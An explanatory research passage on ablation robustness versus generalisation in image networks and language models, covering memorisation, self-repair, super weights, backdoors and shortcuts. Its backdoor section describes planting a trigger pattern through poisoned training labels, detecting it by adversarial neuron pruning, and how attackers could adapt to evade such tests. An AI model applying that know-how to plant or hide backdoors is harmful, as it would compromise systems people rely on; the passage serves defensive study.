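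In a simplified linear model, they calculated how much such removal can help. Each example has *r* useful features and *d* random "barcode" features, which carry no information about the label but allow the model to tell examples apart. After training on *n* examples with some wrong labels, removing the weights on the barcode features reduces the expected squared error on new examples by:

*reduction = label noise variance × d / (n − r − d − 1)*

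With 1,000 examples and ten useful features, removing 100 barcode features reduces the error by about 0.11 times the noise variance, and removing 500 reduces it by about 1.02 times that variance. The formula assumes that the experimenter can remove exactly the barcode features. In a real network, weak but useful features can mix with the ones used for memorisation, and removing both may do more harm than good.

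In one case, removal improved generalisation in small transformers. Each transformer saw a series of input–output pairs that followed a linear rule and had to predict the next output. During training, the models first got better at applying new rules, then got worse at it as they memorised the rules in the training data. Keeping only the top directions in one feedforward layer recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules but reduced performance on the memorised ones. Doing the same in the attention layer of the same block only made the model worse.

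### Ablation curves that mix rules and memorised answers

Random ablation removes units that support a rule, units that store exceptions and units that do both. If a share *s* of the training labels is wrong, the height of the curve at each point is:

*training accuracy = (1 − s) × accuracy on correct labels + s × accuracy on wrong labels*

In the network of Doshi and colleagues, *s* is about 0.35. If random ablation destroyed the memorised answers first, training accuracy would fall from 100% to about 65%, stay there while the rule remained intact, and then fall again. If the rule and the memorised answers failed together, accuracy would fall without levelling off. The area under both curves could be the same, so the ablation AUC cannot show which kind of information a network lost.

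The formula also applies to networks trained on correct labels, if *s* is the share of images that a network has memorised as exceptions. If this share is 2%, losing every memorised answer lowers training accuracy by only 2 points. The curve then depends mostly on how redundantly the network stores what it uses for typical images. A network could have a high AUC because it has many overlapping units for a general rule, even if it has also memorised every unusual image.

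Separate curves for correctly labelled and mislabelled images would help. Experimenters can also compare removing units at random with removing the most or least important ones first. But if the same units support both the rule and the memorised answers, no order of removing whole units can fully separate the two. Experimenters would then have to remove directions or frequencies within the units.

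## Evidence from language models

Most of the evidence linking ablation robustness to generalisation comes from image classifiers and small networks trained on arithmetic. Language models learn from different data, have a different structure and need to memorise more, so the original test does not apply to them directly.

### Why the original test does not transfer directly

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). It usually trains on most of its text only once, as in the dropout experiments of Liu, Bauer and Manning. After one pass, it typically predicts a passage only slightly better than new text, so the generalisation gap is close to zero for good and bad models alike and can't be used to rank them. Models mainly memorise passages that are repeated in their training data.

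Language models also lack the near-perfect training accuracy from which the ablation curves of Morcos and colleagues started. The words "table", "shelf" and "counter" can all follow "She put the cup on the", so even an excellent model often fails to predict the next token. Researchers usually measure the loss instead, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. Different models start from different losses, and the loss has no fixed upper limit. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) found that masking three units in a model with 72 billion weights raised perplexity, an exponential form of the loss, from 5.5 to over 51,000. If one random order removed such units early, its losses could dominate the average over all orders.

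Language models also have to memorise facts to do well. No rule connects the name Honus Wagner with baseball, so a model can complete a sentence about his sport only if it has stored the fact. Unlike a memorised wrong label, this fact is useful in new sentences, but thousands of unrelated facts take up capacity just as random labels do. By the description-length argument, a model that stores more facts could be both more fragile and better at predicting new text. *Reason to Rote* cites earlier work arguing that good performance on rare cases requires memorisation.

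Finally, language models have residual connections, which carry information around each layer. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, instead of replacing what came before:

*final state = initial state + sum of all attention and feedforward outputs*

In a transformer language model, attention layers move information between tokens, and feedforward layers process each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running sum, so removing one layer's output leaves the other terms in place. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that residual networks behave like ensembles of shallower paths, so removing one block does little harm. The ImageNet network of Morcos and colleagues had similar shortcut connections, but their MNIST network did not.

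Language models can be very robust to random ablation. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) found that masking up to 15% of units at random barely changed performance in most cases, whereas masking less than 2% of units, chosen for their role, impaired it. If most language models are this robust, small amounts of random ablation will not distinguish them well.

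### Self-repair

When researchers remove part of a language model, later layers often change their outputs in ways that make up for some of the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways:

- The *direct effect* is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token.
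- The *total effect* is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt.

Removing a layer should lower the score of the model's preferred token by at least the layer's direct effect on that score, because later layers may also need its output. McGrath and colleagues found that the score fell by less than this for most layers and prompts. After they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late feedforward layers, which normally lower the preferred token's score, also lowered it less. For middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Earlier researchers had suggested that dropout causes this self-repair, but McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout.

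Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several families of models when they removed single attention heads, the parts that make up an attention layer. They used ordinary training text and defined self-repair as follows:

*self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect*

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the correct token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. On average, later parts of the model compensated for only some of the loss. How much they compensated varied greatly between tokens, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

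Some of this happens without any other component taking over. Before calculating the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. If *S* is the size before ablation and *S′* the size afterwards, and no other component changes, then:

*change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect*

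Suppose the original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and *S* is 2% larger than *S′*. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so rescaling alone offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that rescaling accounts for up to 30% of self-repair. Setting a head's output to zero can change the stream's size more than setting it to other values.

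Another cause is that some components partly cancel the output of earlier ones. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of opposition is the main explanation. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion weights judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two units carried over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers weakened the signal in these units step by step and measured how much each of 81 later units and directions contributed to the verdict. The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

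*contribution = a + γλ*

λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 with the signal removed and −1 with it reversed. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components. It was negative for 52 of these, so they supported the verdict more, or opposed it less, as the signal weakened. The straight line suggests that these components respond to the signal all the time, and that ablation affects them by changing the signal rather than by switching them on. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the effect here. However, Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task, and chose components whose outputs favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

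By contrast, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes some components as dormant backups. It returns to the GPT-2 task of working out which of two people receives an object. Three attention heads carry out much of this computation, but removing them reduced the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

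Both accounts can be right. In Ahmad and colleagues' formula, a component with *a* = 2 and γ = −2 contributes nothing in the intact model and 2 when the signal is gone, so it would look dormant even though it responds steadily to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads from the GPT-2 task, and seven followed a straight line with a negative slope.

Compensation depends on which part is removed as well as on how much damage removing it does. When Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, their method no longer identified the known backups. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* similarly reports that compensation in a vision model with residual connections depended on what the removed block computed rather than on the size of the disturbance.

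Removing one component at a time can therefore understate what it normally does. McGrath and colleagues warn that more important components may even be more likely to appear robust to ablation. Self-repair is less of a problem for the cumulative test, which measures the whole network's tolerance of damage and eventually removes the backups too. But self-repair can still keep the early part of the curve flat for reasons unrelated to generalisation, such as rescaling. In that case, a high ablation AUC in a language model would be weak evidence that the model had learned general rules.

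### Memorised answers that depend on reasoning

*Reason to Rote* tested whether language models store memorised answers separately from the steps they use to reason. It trained small transformers on two tasks, with about 5% of the training answers wrong. The tasks were adding four-digit numbers and answering questions that require combining two facts, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?"

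In the addition task, the model first learned the rule and gave nearly 100% correct answers even to the sums with wrong labels. It memorised the wrong answers only later. Even after that, it calculated many of the correct answers in its middle layers before replacing them in the last layer.

In the two-fact task, a model could memorise a wrong answer from the question alone, without identifying the mentor. To test whether it did, the researchers trained linear probes to detect the mentor in a layer's activations and deleted the directions the probes used. They repeated this until the probes' accuracy fell below 10%. The deletion substantially lowered the probability of the memorised wrong answers, although it harmed correct answers to new questions more. Memorisation therefore relied partly on the intermediate step of identifying the mentor.

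Switching off important attention heads in this task also harmed correct answers to new questions more than memorised ones. The shuffled-label experiments would suggest the opposite, but the researchers chose heads that carry out particular steps of the reasoning. A multi-step calculation can fail when one step is missing, while the memorised answers drew on several parts of the question. In the addition task, heads that read the first digits mattered more for correct sums, while heads that read the second digits mattered more for memorised ones.

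The model also used many of the same feedforward units for the memorised sums as for the rule. For one memorised sum, the most influential unit's activation fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards, while its general pattern of activity stayed much the same. Replacing the later layers' activations with those from before memorisation removed most of the wrong answers and barely affected new sums. Ablating the units would risk losing both the memorised answers and the rule.

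### Separating memorised text

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found a similar overlap in models trained on text. They trained a model with 344 million weights on 20,000 short stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. They then tried to find and remove the units responsible for memorising the repeated stories. The attempt harmed predictions on new stories more than removing memorised strings of random tokens did. Unlike a random string, a repeated story shares its grammar and vocabulary with other stories.

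They also prove, for a simplified linear model, that training can favour this overlap because it requires smaller weights. Suppose a model already uses four directions, each with strength 0.1, and must add a response of size 2 to memorise one example. Putting the whole response in a new direction adds 4 to the sum of squared weights. Spreading it equally across the new direction and the existing four increases each strength by 0.4 and adds only 1.12. The proof assumes that spreading the response this way can also fit the data.

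Ghosal and colleagues next tried to force memorisation into separate units. During training, the repeated stories could change only the weights of "memorisation" units in the feedforward layers, and the other stories could change only those of "generalisation" units. Even with all its units on, the resulting model predicted new stories much worse than a normally trained model, probably because the generalisation units could not learn from the repeated stories. Removing the memorisation units made these predictions even worse, and this effect grew as training went on.

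The sensitivity grew even though the memorisation units had learned only from repeated stories. These units were still active when the model processed other stories, so the generalisation units adapted to their outputs. Suppose the correct output is 10 and the memorisation units happen to contribute 2. The generalisation units will learn to contribute 8, and removing the memorisation units will leave the output at 8. A unit can therefore look important for new text in an ablation test even if it has stored nothing useful about that text.

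Ghosal and colleagues propose an alternative, memorization sinks, which adapts example-tied dropout to text. In their main experiment, 70% of the feedforward units were shared, meaning they were on for every story. The other 30% were sinks, and each story had its own fixed selection of 30% of these, which were the only sinks on when the model trained on that story. Each sink was off for most other stories, which protected what it had memorised and kept the shared units from depending on it. After training, the researchers removed all the sinks.

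The remaining model predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained one, and better than one trained without the repeated stories. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from near zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them, so the shared units still held some memorised text. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens, the method closed at least half the gap in loss between repeated and new stories.

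The method depends on recognising when a text is a repeat. It still worked when 10% of the repeats had the wrong identifier, but worked much less well when 50% did. It also reduced performance on new text, especially in smaller models. None of these experiments measured robustness to random ablation, but they suggest that random ablation would damage memorised text and general skills together in ordinary language models.

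### Ablation results and model quality

Two studies from 2025 report ablation results that could be mistaken for evidence about generalisation. Neither measured a generalisation gap.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, looked for units that behave similarly in five separately trained copies of the smallest GPT-2 model. For each unit, they found the most strongly correlated unit in another copy, using activations on 5 million tokens. They called the unit universal if this correlation was more than 0.5 above the highest correlation they got after randomly mixing the other copy's units. The share of universal units rose from 4.7% to 5.7% between 100,000 and 300,000 training steps.

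Ablating the universal units raised the loss and changed the models' predictions much more than ablating other units did, especially in the first layer. Nandan and colleagues say they compared the universal units with *all* non-universal units, about 94% of the total. It would be surprising if removing so many had little effect, so the comparison group may have been smaller.

Universal units may hold general rules, since accidental details should differ between copies. But they may also hold memorised text, because models trained on the same text can memorise the same passages, just as the image classifiers of Attri and Guth came to agree on their random training labels. The study shows that these units matter for prediction, but it did not compare training text with new text, or better models with worse ones.

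Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, studied fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular purpose. They ranked units in models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families by their average activation on medical articles, then set the most active ones to zero. Removing the top 1% lowered performance on medical tests by 20% on average, removing the top 5% lowered it by 62.6%, and removing all the units they identified lowered it by 93%. These are relative drops, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 64% counts as 20%.

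Both the models fine-tuned on medicine and those fine-tuned to follow instructions in general were more robust than the original models when the top 1% of units were removed. The medical tests measure performance on questions outside the training set, unless those questions had leaked into the training data. But Tanwar and colleagues did not compare this performance with performance on training examples, so they did not show that the more robust models had memorised less.

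Fine-tuning could also have improved robustness on these tests in other ways. For example, fine-tuned models may be better at answering in the required format, while a damaged original model may lose marks for getting the format wrong. The comparison covers only two model families, each with one original model and two fine-tuned versions, and concerns the most active units rather than random ones.

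A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that correlates ablation robustness with held-out performance across language models. Researchers could run one by training many models of the same design and size while varying how often some passages repeat in the training data. They could then ablate the same share of randomly chosen units in each model and record the rise in loss separately for repeated passages, text seen once and new text. They would also need to compare models with similar losses before ablation.

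## Using ablation to look for structural weaknesses

Ablation could also be used to check a single trained network for weaknesses that high accuracy on ordinary test images doesn't rule out. The network may have memorised wrong labels, depend on a few units, contain a hidden response planted by an attacker, or rely on cues that only work in its training data. Ablation can help find some of these weaknesses, but usually only if experimenters choose which units to disturb.

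### Mislabelled examples

Large datasets contain labelling errors, and networks often memorise them. Maini and colleagues found that a network's answer changes after fewer channel removals for a mislabelled image than for a correctly labelled one. They used this to build a detector that counts the removals needed to change the answer for an image and flags the image if the count is below a threshold.

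The detector's performance was measured by the area under the ROC curve, which is unrelated to the ablation AUC. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen mislabelled image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, the detector scored 0.89. A method based on how late in training the network learns an image scored 0.87, and one based on how quickly the network forgets an image when further training leaves it out scored 0.93.

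The difference between 0.89 and 0.93 matters to anyone checking the flagged images by hand. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 images have wrong labels, and suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width for correct and incorrect labels. A detector with an area of 0.89 that catches 4,000 of the errors would also flag about 8,400 correctly labelled images, so only a third of its flags would be right. With an area of 0.93, it would flag about 4,800.

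Counting removals needs only the finished network and the suspect image with its label, whereas the other methods require either further training or records from the original training. But a low count may also mean that the network has memorised an unusual image with a correct label, so a person still has to look at the image.

### Single points of failure

Some language models stop working when they lose a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion weights to zero. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. When they instead removed 7,000 of the model's other largest weights, accuracy fell only to 69%.

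To find super weights, they run one prompt through the model and look for a feedforward layer where both the input and the output of the last weight matrix contain a huge spike. The weight connecting the two spikes is a candidate. No model they examined had more than six super weights. In Llama-7B, the super weight produces a very large activation, which the residual stream carries through the rest of the model. Restoring this activation after removing the weight brought average accuracy back to only about 50%, so the loss of the activation explains only part of the damage.

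*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that removing the published super weights from each of five models raised perplexity enormously. Removing the largest weights from five other models had no observed effect. Yu and colleagues had already found that a weight's size is a poor guide to whether it is a super weight, so the second five models may still have super weights that were not removed.

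The choice of test also affects how bad the damage looks. When Subramanian and colleagues removed two weights from OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to about 42,000, but accuracy on four-option science questions fell only from 73% to 61%. A model that can no longer write coherent text may still rank four answers fairly well.

Many newer models divide each feedforward layer into parallel "experts" and send each token to only a few of them. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li et al., 2025) reports the effect of removing ten of the 15,677 experts in DeepSeek-R1, an open model trained to reason at length. Accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 97.6% to 4%, whereas removing random experts left it at 98%. Individual super weights seem to be less common in such models. A company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025),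 reports finding them in only one of the four models tested.

Removing units one at a time can miss a weakness that appears only when several are removed together. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* searched 21 language models for small sets of critical units and found sets of 3 to 45 units. The smallest Llama model tested had four critical units and a perplexity of 17.9. Removing any three of them left perplexity below 25, but removing all four raised it to about 1.6 million.

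Random ablation would rarely remove all four units early on. If there were only one critical unit, each random order would have a one in ten chance of including it in the first 10% of units removed. Even then, averaging over ten orders might turn one complete collapse into a modest dip in the curve. Plotting each order separately would show the collapse.

### Do fragile models generalise badly?

There is little evidence that models with critical weights generalise worse than others. DeepSeek-R1 did very well on maths problems while depending on ten experts. Ablating three units was enough to disable both the smallest and the largest Qwen2.5 models, although their perplexities before ablation were 18.2 and 10.2. None of these studies compared the number of critical units with a generalisation gap.

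The number of units that must be ablated to disable a model can also differ greatly between models of similar size. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) tested two models that process both images and text, each with about 7 billion weights, and reports that ablating five units was enough to disable one, while the other required at least 1,200. These counts depend on the search method, because a better search might find a smaller set.

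Research suggests that very large activations arise more from the training algorithm than from memorisation. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) compared three copies of a model with 410 million weights, each trained from a different random seed. The three channels with the largest activations were different in every copy. In a smaller model, weight decay controlled whether the overall scale of the activations kept rising or began to fall. McClendon and colleagues also cite other researchers who changed the optimiser and trained a model with 1.4 billion weights without the usual extreme activations.

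Researchers could test whether extreme activations affect generalisation by training pairs of models on the same data, one with extreme activations and one without, and comparing their losses on new text. Until someone does this, a critical weight is best seen as a reliability problem. It matters for hardware faults, tampering and compression that stores weights less precisely. Yu and colleagues found that simple rounding worked much better when they kept the few critical values at full precision.

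### Backdoors

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a pattern, such as a small checkerboard, to some training images and labels them all as one target class. The trained network classifies ordinary images normally but outputs the target class whenever the pattern appears. Accuracy on held-out images does not reveal the backdoor, because those images do not contain the pattern.

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for backdoors by changing each unit slightly instead of removing it:

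*output = ReLU((1 + δ) × weighted sum of inputs + (1 + ξ) × bias)*

Here δ and ξ are small numbers, different for each unit and limited to a set range. Wu and Wang used gradients to search for the values that most reduced accuracy on clean images. They compared three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one normal and two with backdoors. For the same size of change, the networks with backdoors made more errors, and most of these errors were predictions of the attacker's target class.

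Their explanation is that the units behind a backdoor are almost inactive on clean images. A small change to the weights and biases of these units can activate them without the pattern. The ordinary ablation test is unsuitable here because setting an inactive unit to zero changes almost nothing, so an ablation curve for clean images could look the same with or without the backdoor.

Wu and Wang then used this sensitivity to repair networks. Their method gives each unit a multiplier between 0 and 1 and adjusts the multipliers to minimise:

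*α × loss on clean images + (1 − α) × worst loss after small changes to the units*

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between accuracy and resistance to such changes. The method then removes every unit whose multiplier is below a threshold. With only 500 clean images, it reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2%, while accuracy fell by 1.5 points. An older pruning method left the attack success rate at about 21%.

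Later work shows that the loss of accuracy depends heavily on how the defender chooses the threshold. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) applied the method to networks trained with at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor. These networks lost about 2.5 points of accuracy when the researchers chose the threshold using the attack's measured success rate. A real defender can't measure this rate because they don't know the pattern. With a rule that did not use the success rate, the loss rose to 6.4 points.

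Removing units that respond strongly to small changes can therefore damage a healthy network, so such damage is not evidence of a backdoor. Errors concentrated in one class are not evidence either, because Wu and Wang's normal network also favoured one wrong class. Someone inspecting a downloaded network would need a clean network of the same design for comparison.

Attackers can also adapt. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which compares 20 attacks and 32 defences, describes an arms race in which new methods quickly fail once someone breaks their assumptions. An attacker might avoid a test that looks for units inactive on clean images by spreading the backdoor over units that are also active on those images.

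### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the correct label in the training data but not elsewhere. If almost every training photograph of a ship shows blue water, a network can do well by recognising the water, but it will then fail on a ship in dry dock.

A network that recognises ships by the water around them could easily pass an ablation test. "Blue water means ship" is a simple rule that covers thousands of images, so by the description-length argument it should take up little of the network's capacity. If 200 units all respond to water, removing half of them at random may leave enough signal for the right answer, and the ablation AUC would be high. The generalisation gap would also be small, because ships in a test set from the same source are also on water.

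Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022), in *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, measured how varied each unit's activations were and how much information different units shared. Activity was less diverse in networks that relied on shortcuts and more diverse in networks that had memorised shuffled labels. A score that treats low diversity as a sign of good generalisation would therefore detect memorised labels but miss shortcuts.

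If lower diversity means that more units carry the same cue, shortcut learners might even be unusually robust to random ablation. Bansal and colleagues did not run the cumulative ablation test, so this is an inference from the units' activity. The audit by Nakai and colleagues also gives reason for caution, because measures that predicted performance on clean images were unreliable on altered ones.

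Targeted ablation is more useful once someone suspects a particular cue. An experimenter could find the units that respond to water in images without ships, remove them, and check whether accuracy on ships falls more than it does after removing other, equally active units. A larger fall would show that the network depends on water, but this method can't reveal a cue nobody has thought of.

### Choosing between two networks

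Even where robustness and generalisation are correlated, the correlation may be too weak to guide a choice between two networks. Kendall's tau converts directly into the chance of choosing correctly. If there are no ties:

*chance of choosing the better network = (1 + tau) / 2*

Here are the results for the 324 networks that Kuhn and colleagues trained, where "better" means having a smaller generalisation gap:

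| Measure | Networks compared | Tau | Chance of a correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prunability | All pairs | 0.65 | 82% |
| Prunability | Differing in one setting other than dropout | 0.10 | 55% |
| Normalised margins | All pairs | 0.81 | 90% |
| Normalised margins | Differing in one setting other than dropout | 0.21 | 60% |

Prunability correctly picks which of two networks generalises better about four times in five when their dropout rates may differ. When the networks have the same dropout rate and differ in only one other setting, it is barely better than chance. These figures are for removing weights, and no comparable tau exists for removing units. Morcos and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.914 for ablation AUC, which would mean a correct choice about 87% of the time if both quantities were normally distributed, although badly trained networks may have inflated the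 correlation.

Testing networks on held-out labelled images is usually simpler and more accurate than ablation. If one network classifies 90% of new images correctly, another classifies 88%, and their mistakes are independent, the better network would score higher on 1,000 held-out images about 92% of the time. About 400 images would match the 82% in the table, and eight images, with ties broken at random, would match the 55%.

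The comparison is rough because tau covers both pairs with large differences and pairs with small ones. Still, it probably understates the value of held-out data, because real networks tend to make mistakes on the same difficult images, which makes the difference between them easier to measure.

Sometimes no suitable held-out set exists. In a study of a rare disease, researchers may need every labelled scan for training. A language model's test questions may have leaked into its training text, or a company may release a model without saying what data it used. Even then, there may be better options than ablation. With a small dataset, researchers can use cross-validation, training several networks and leaving out a different part of the data each time. This uses every example for both training and testing, but it takes more computation.

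Ablation AUC also needs data, normally the training set. It is most useful when the training data is available, none of it can be spared for testing, and training several networks would take too much compute. Disturbing units is easier to justify when looking for backdoors and critical weights, because ordinary held-out accuracy doesn't measure these weaknesses.

### A testing procedure

The following procedure avoids the main problems found in earlier experiments:

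1. Compare networks of the same design, with the same width, dropout rate and learning-rate schedule and nearly equal training accuracy. Include at least one network known not to have the suspected weakness.
2. Ablate units in at least ten random orders, one layer at a time and with the same replacement value. Divide each curve by its starting accuracy, and plot the individual orders as well as their average.
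3. Ablate units in targeted orders too, for example starting with the most active or the most class-selective. Remove units in groups as well as singly, and record accuracy for each class. Compare the results with those for random units that are equally active.
4. Repeat everything on networks trained from several random seeds, and report the spread.
5. Run the same tests on a network with a deliberately planted weakness, such as wrong labels or a backdoor. If they don't detect it there, a normal result on another network means little.
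6. Confirm anything suspicious with a different kind of test.

Matching the networks' training schedules matters because a poor schedule can distort the comparison. Xu and colleagues trained networks with settings that differed only in whether the learning rate fell during training. When it stayed constant, three methods for removing backdoors appeared to raise accuracy by an average of 1.8 points, even though the networks had no working backdoor. When it fell normally, the same methods lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. The further training involved in these methods had made up for the poor schedule. An ablation study could be misleading in the same way if one of its networks had not finished learning.

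The spread across seeds shows whether a difference could be due to chance. Suppose that five networks trained with one setting have an average ablation AUC of 0.71, five trained with another have an average of 0.68, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.04. The standard error of the difference is then:

*0.04 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.025*

The difference of 0.03 is only 1.2 standard errors, so it is weak evidence. With language models, it makes more sense to compare the number of critical units in each copy than their identities, since the channels with extreme activations change from seed to seed. Self-repair is another reason to remove units in groups, because later layers may compensate for the loss of a single unit.

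The right way to confirm a finding depends on the weakness:

| Finding | Confirming test |
|---|---|
| Very few removals change the answer for one image | Check the label by hand, then retrain without the image and see whether the prediction changes |
| A few units or weights disable the network | Repeat with other inputs and another replacement value |
| Small changes to units send many images to one class | Search for an input pattern that does the same |
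| Accuracy on ships depends on units that respond to water | Test on ships without water, and on water without ships |
| Accuracy falls unusually fast under random ablation | Measure accuracy on held-out data, or use cross-validation |
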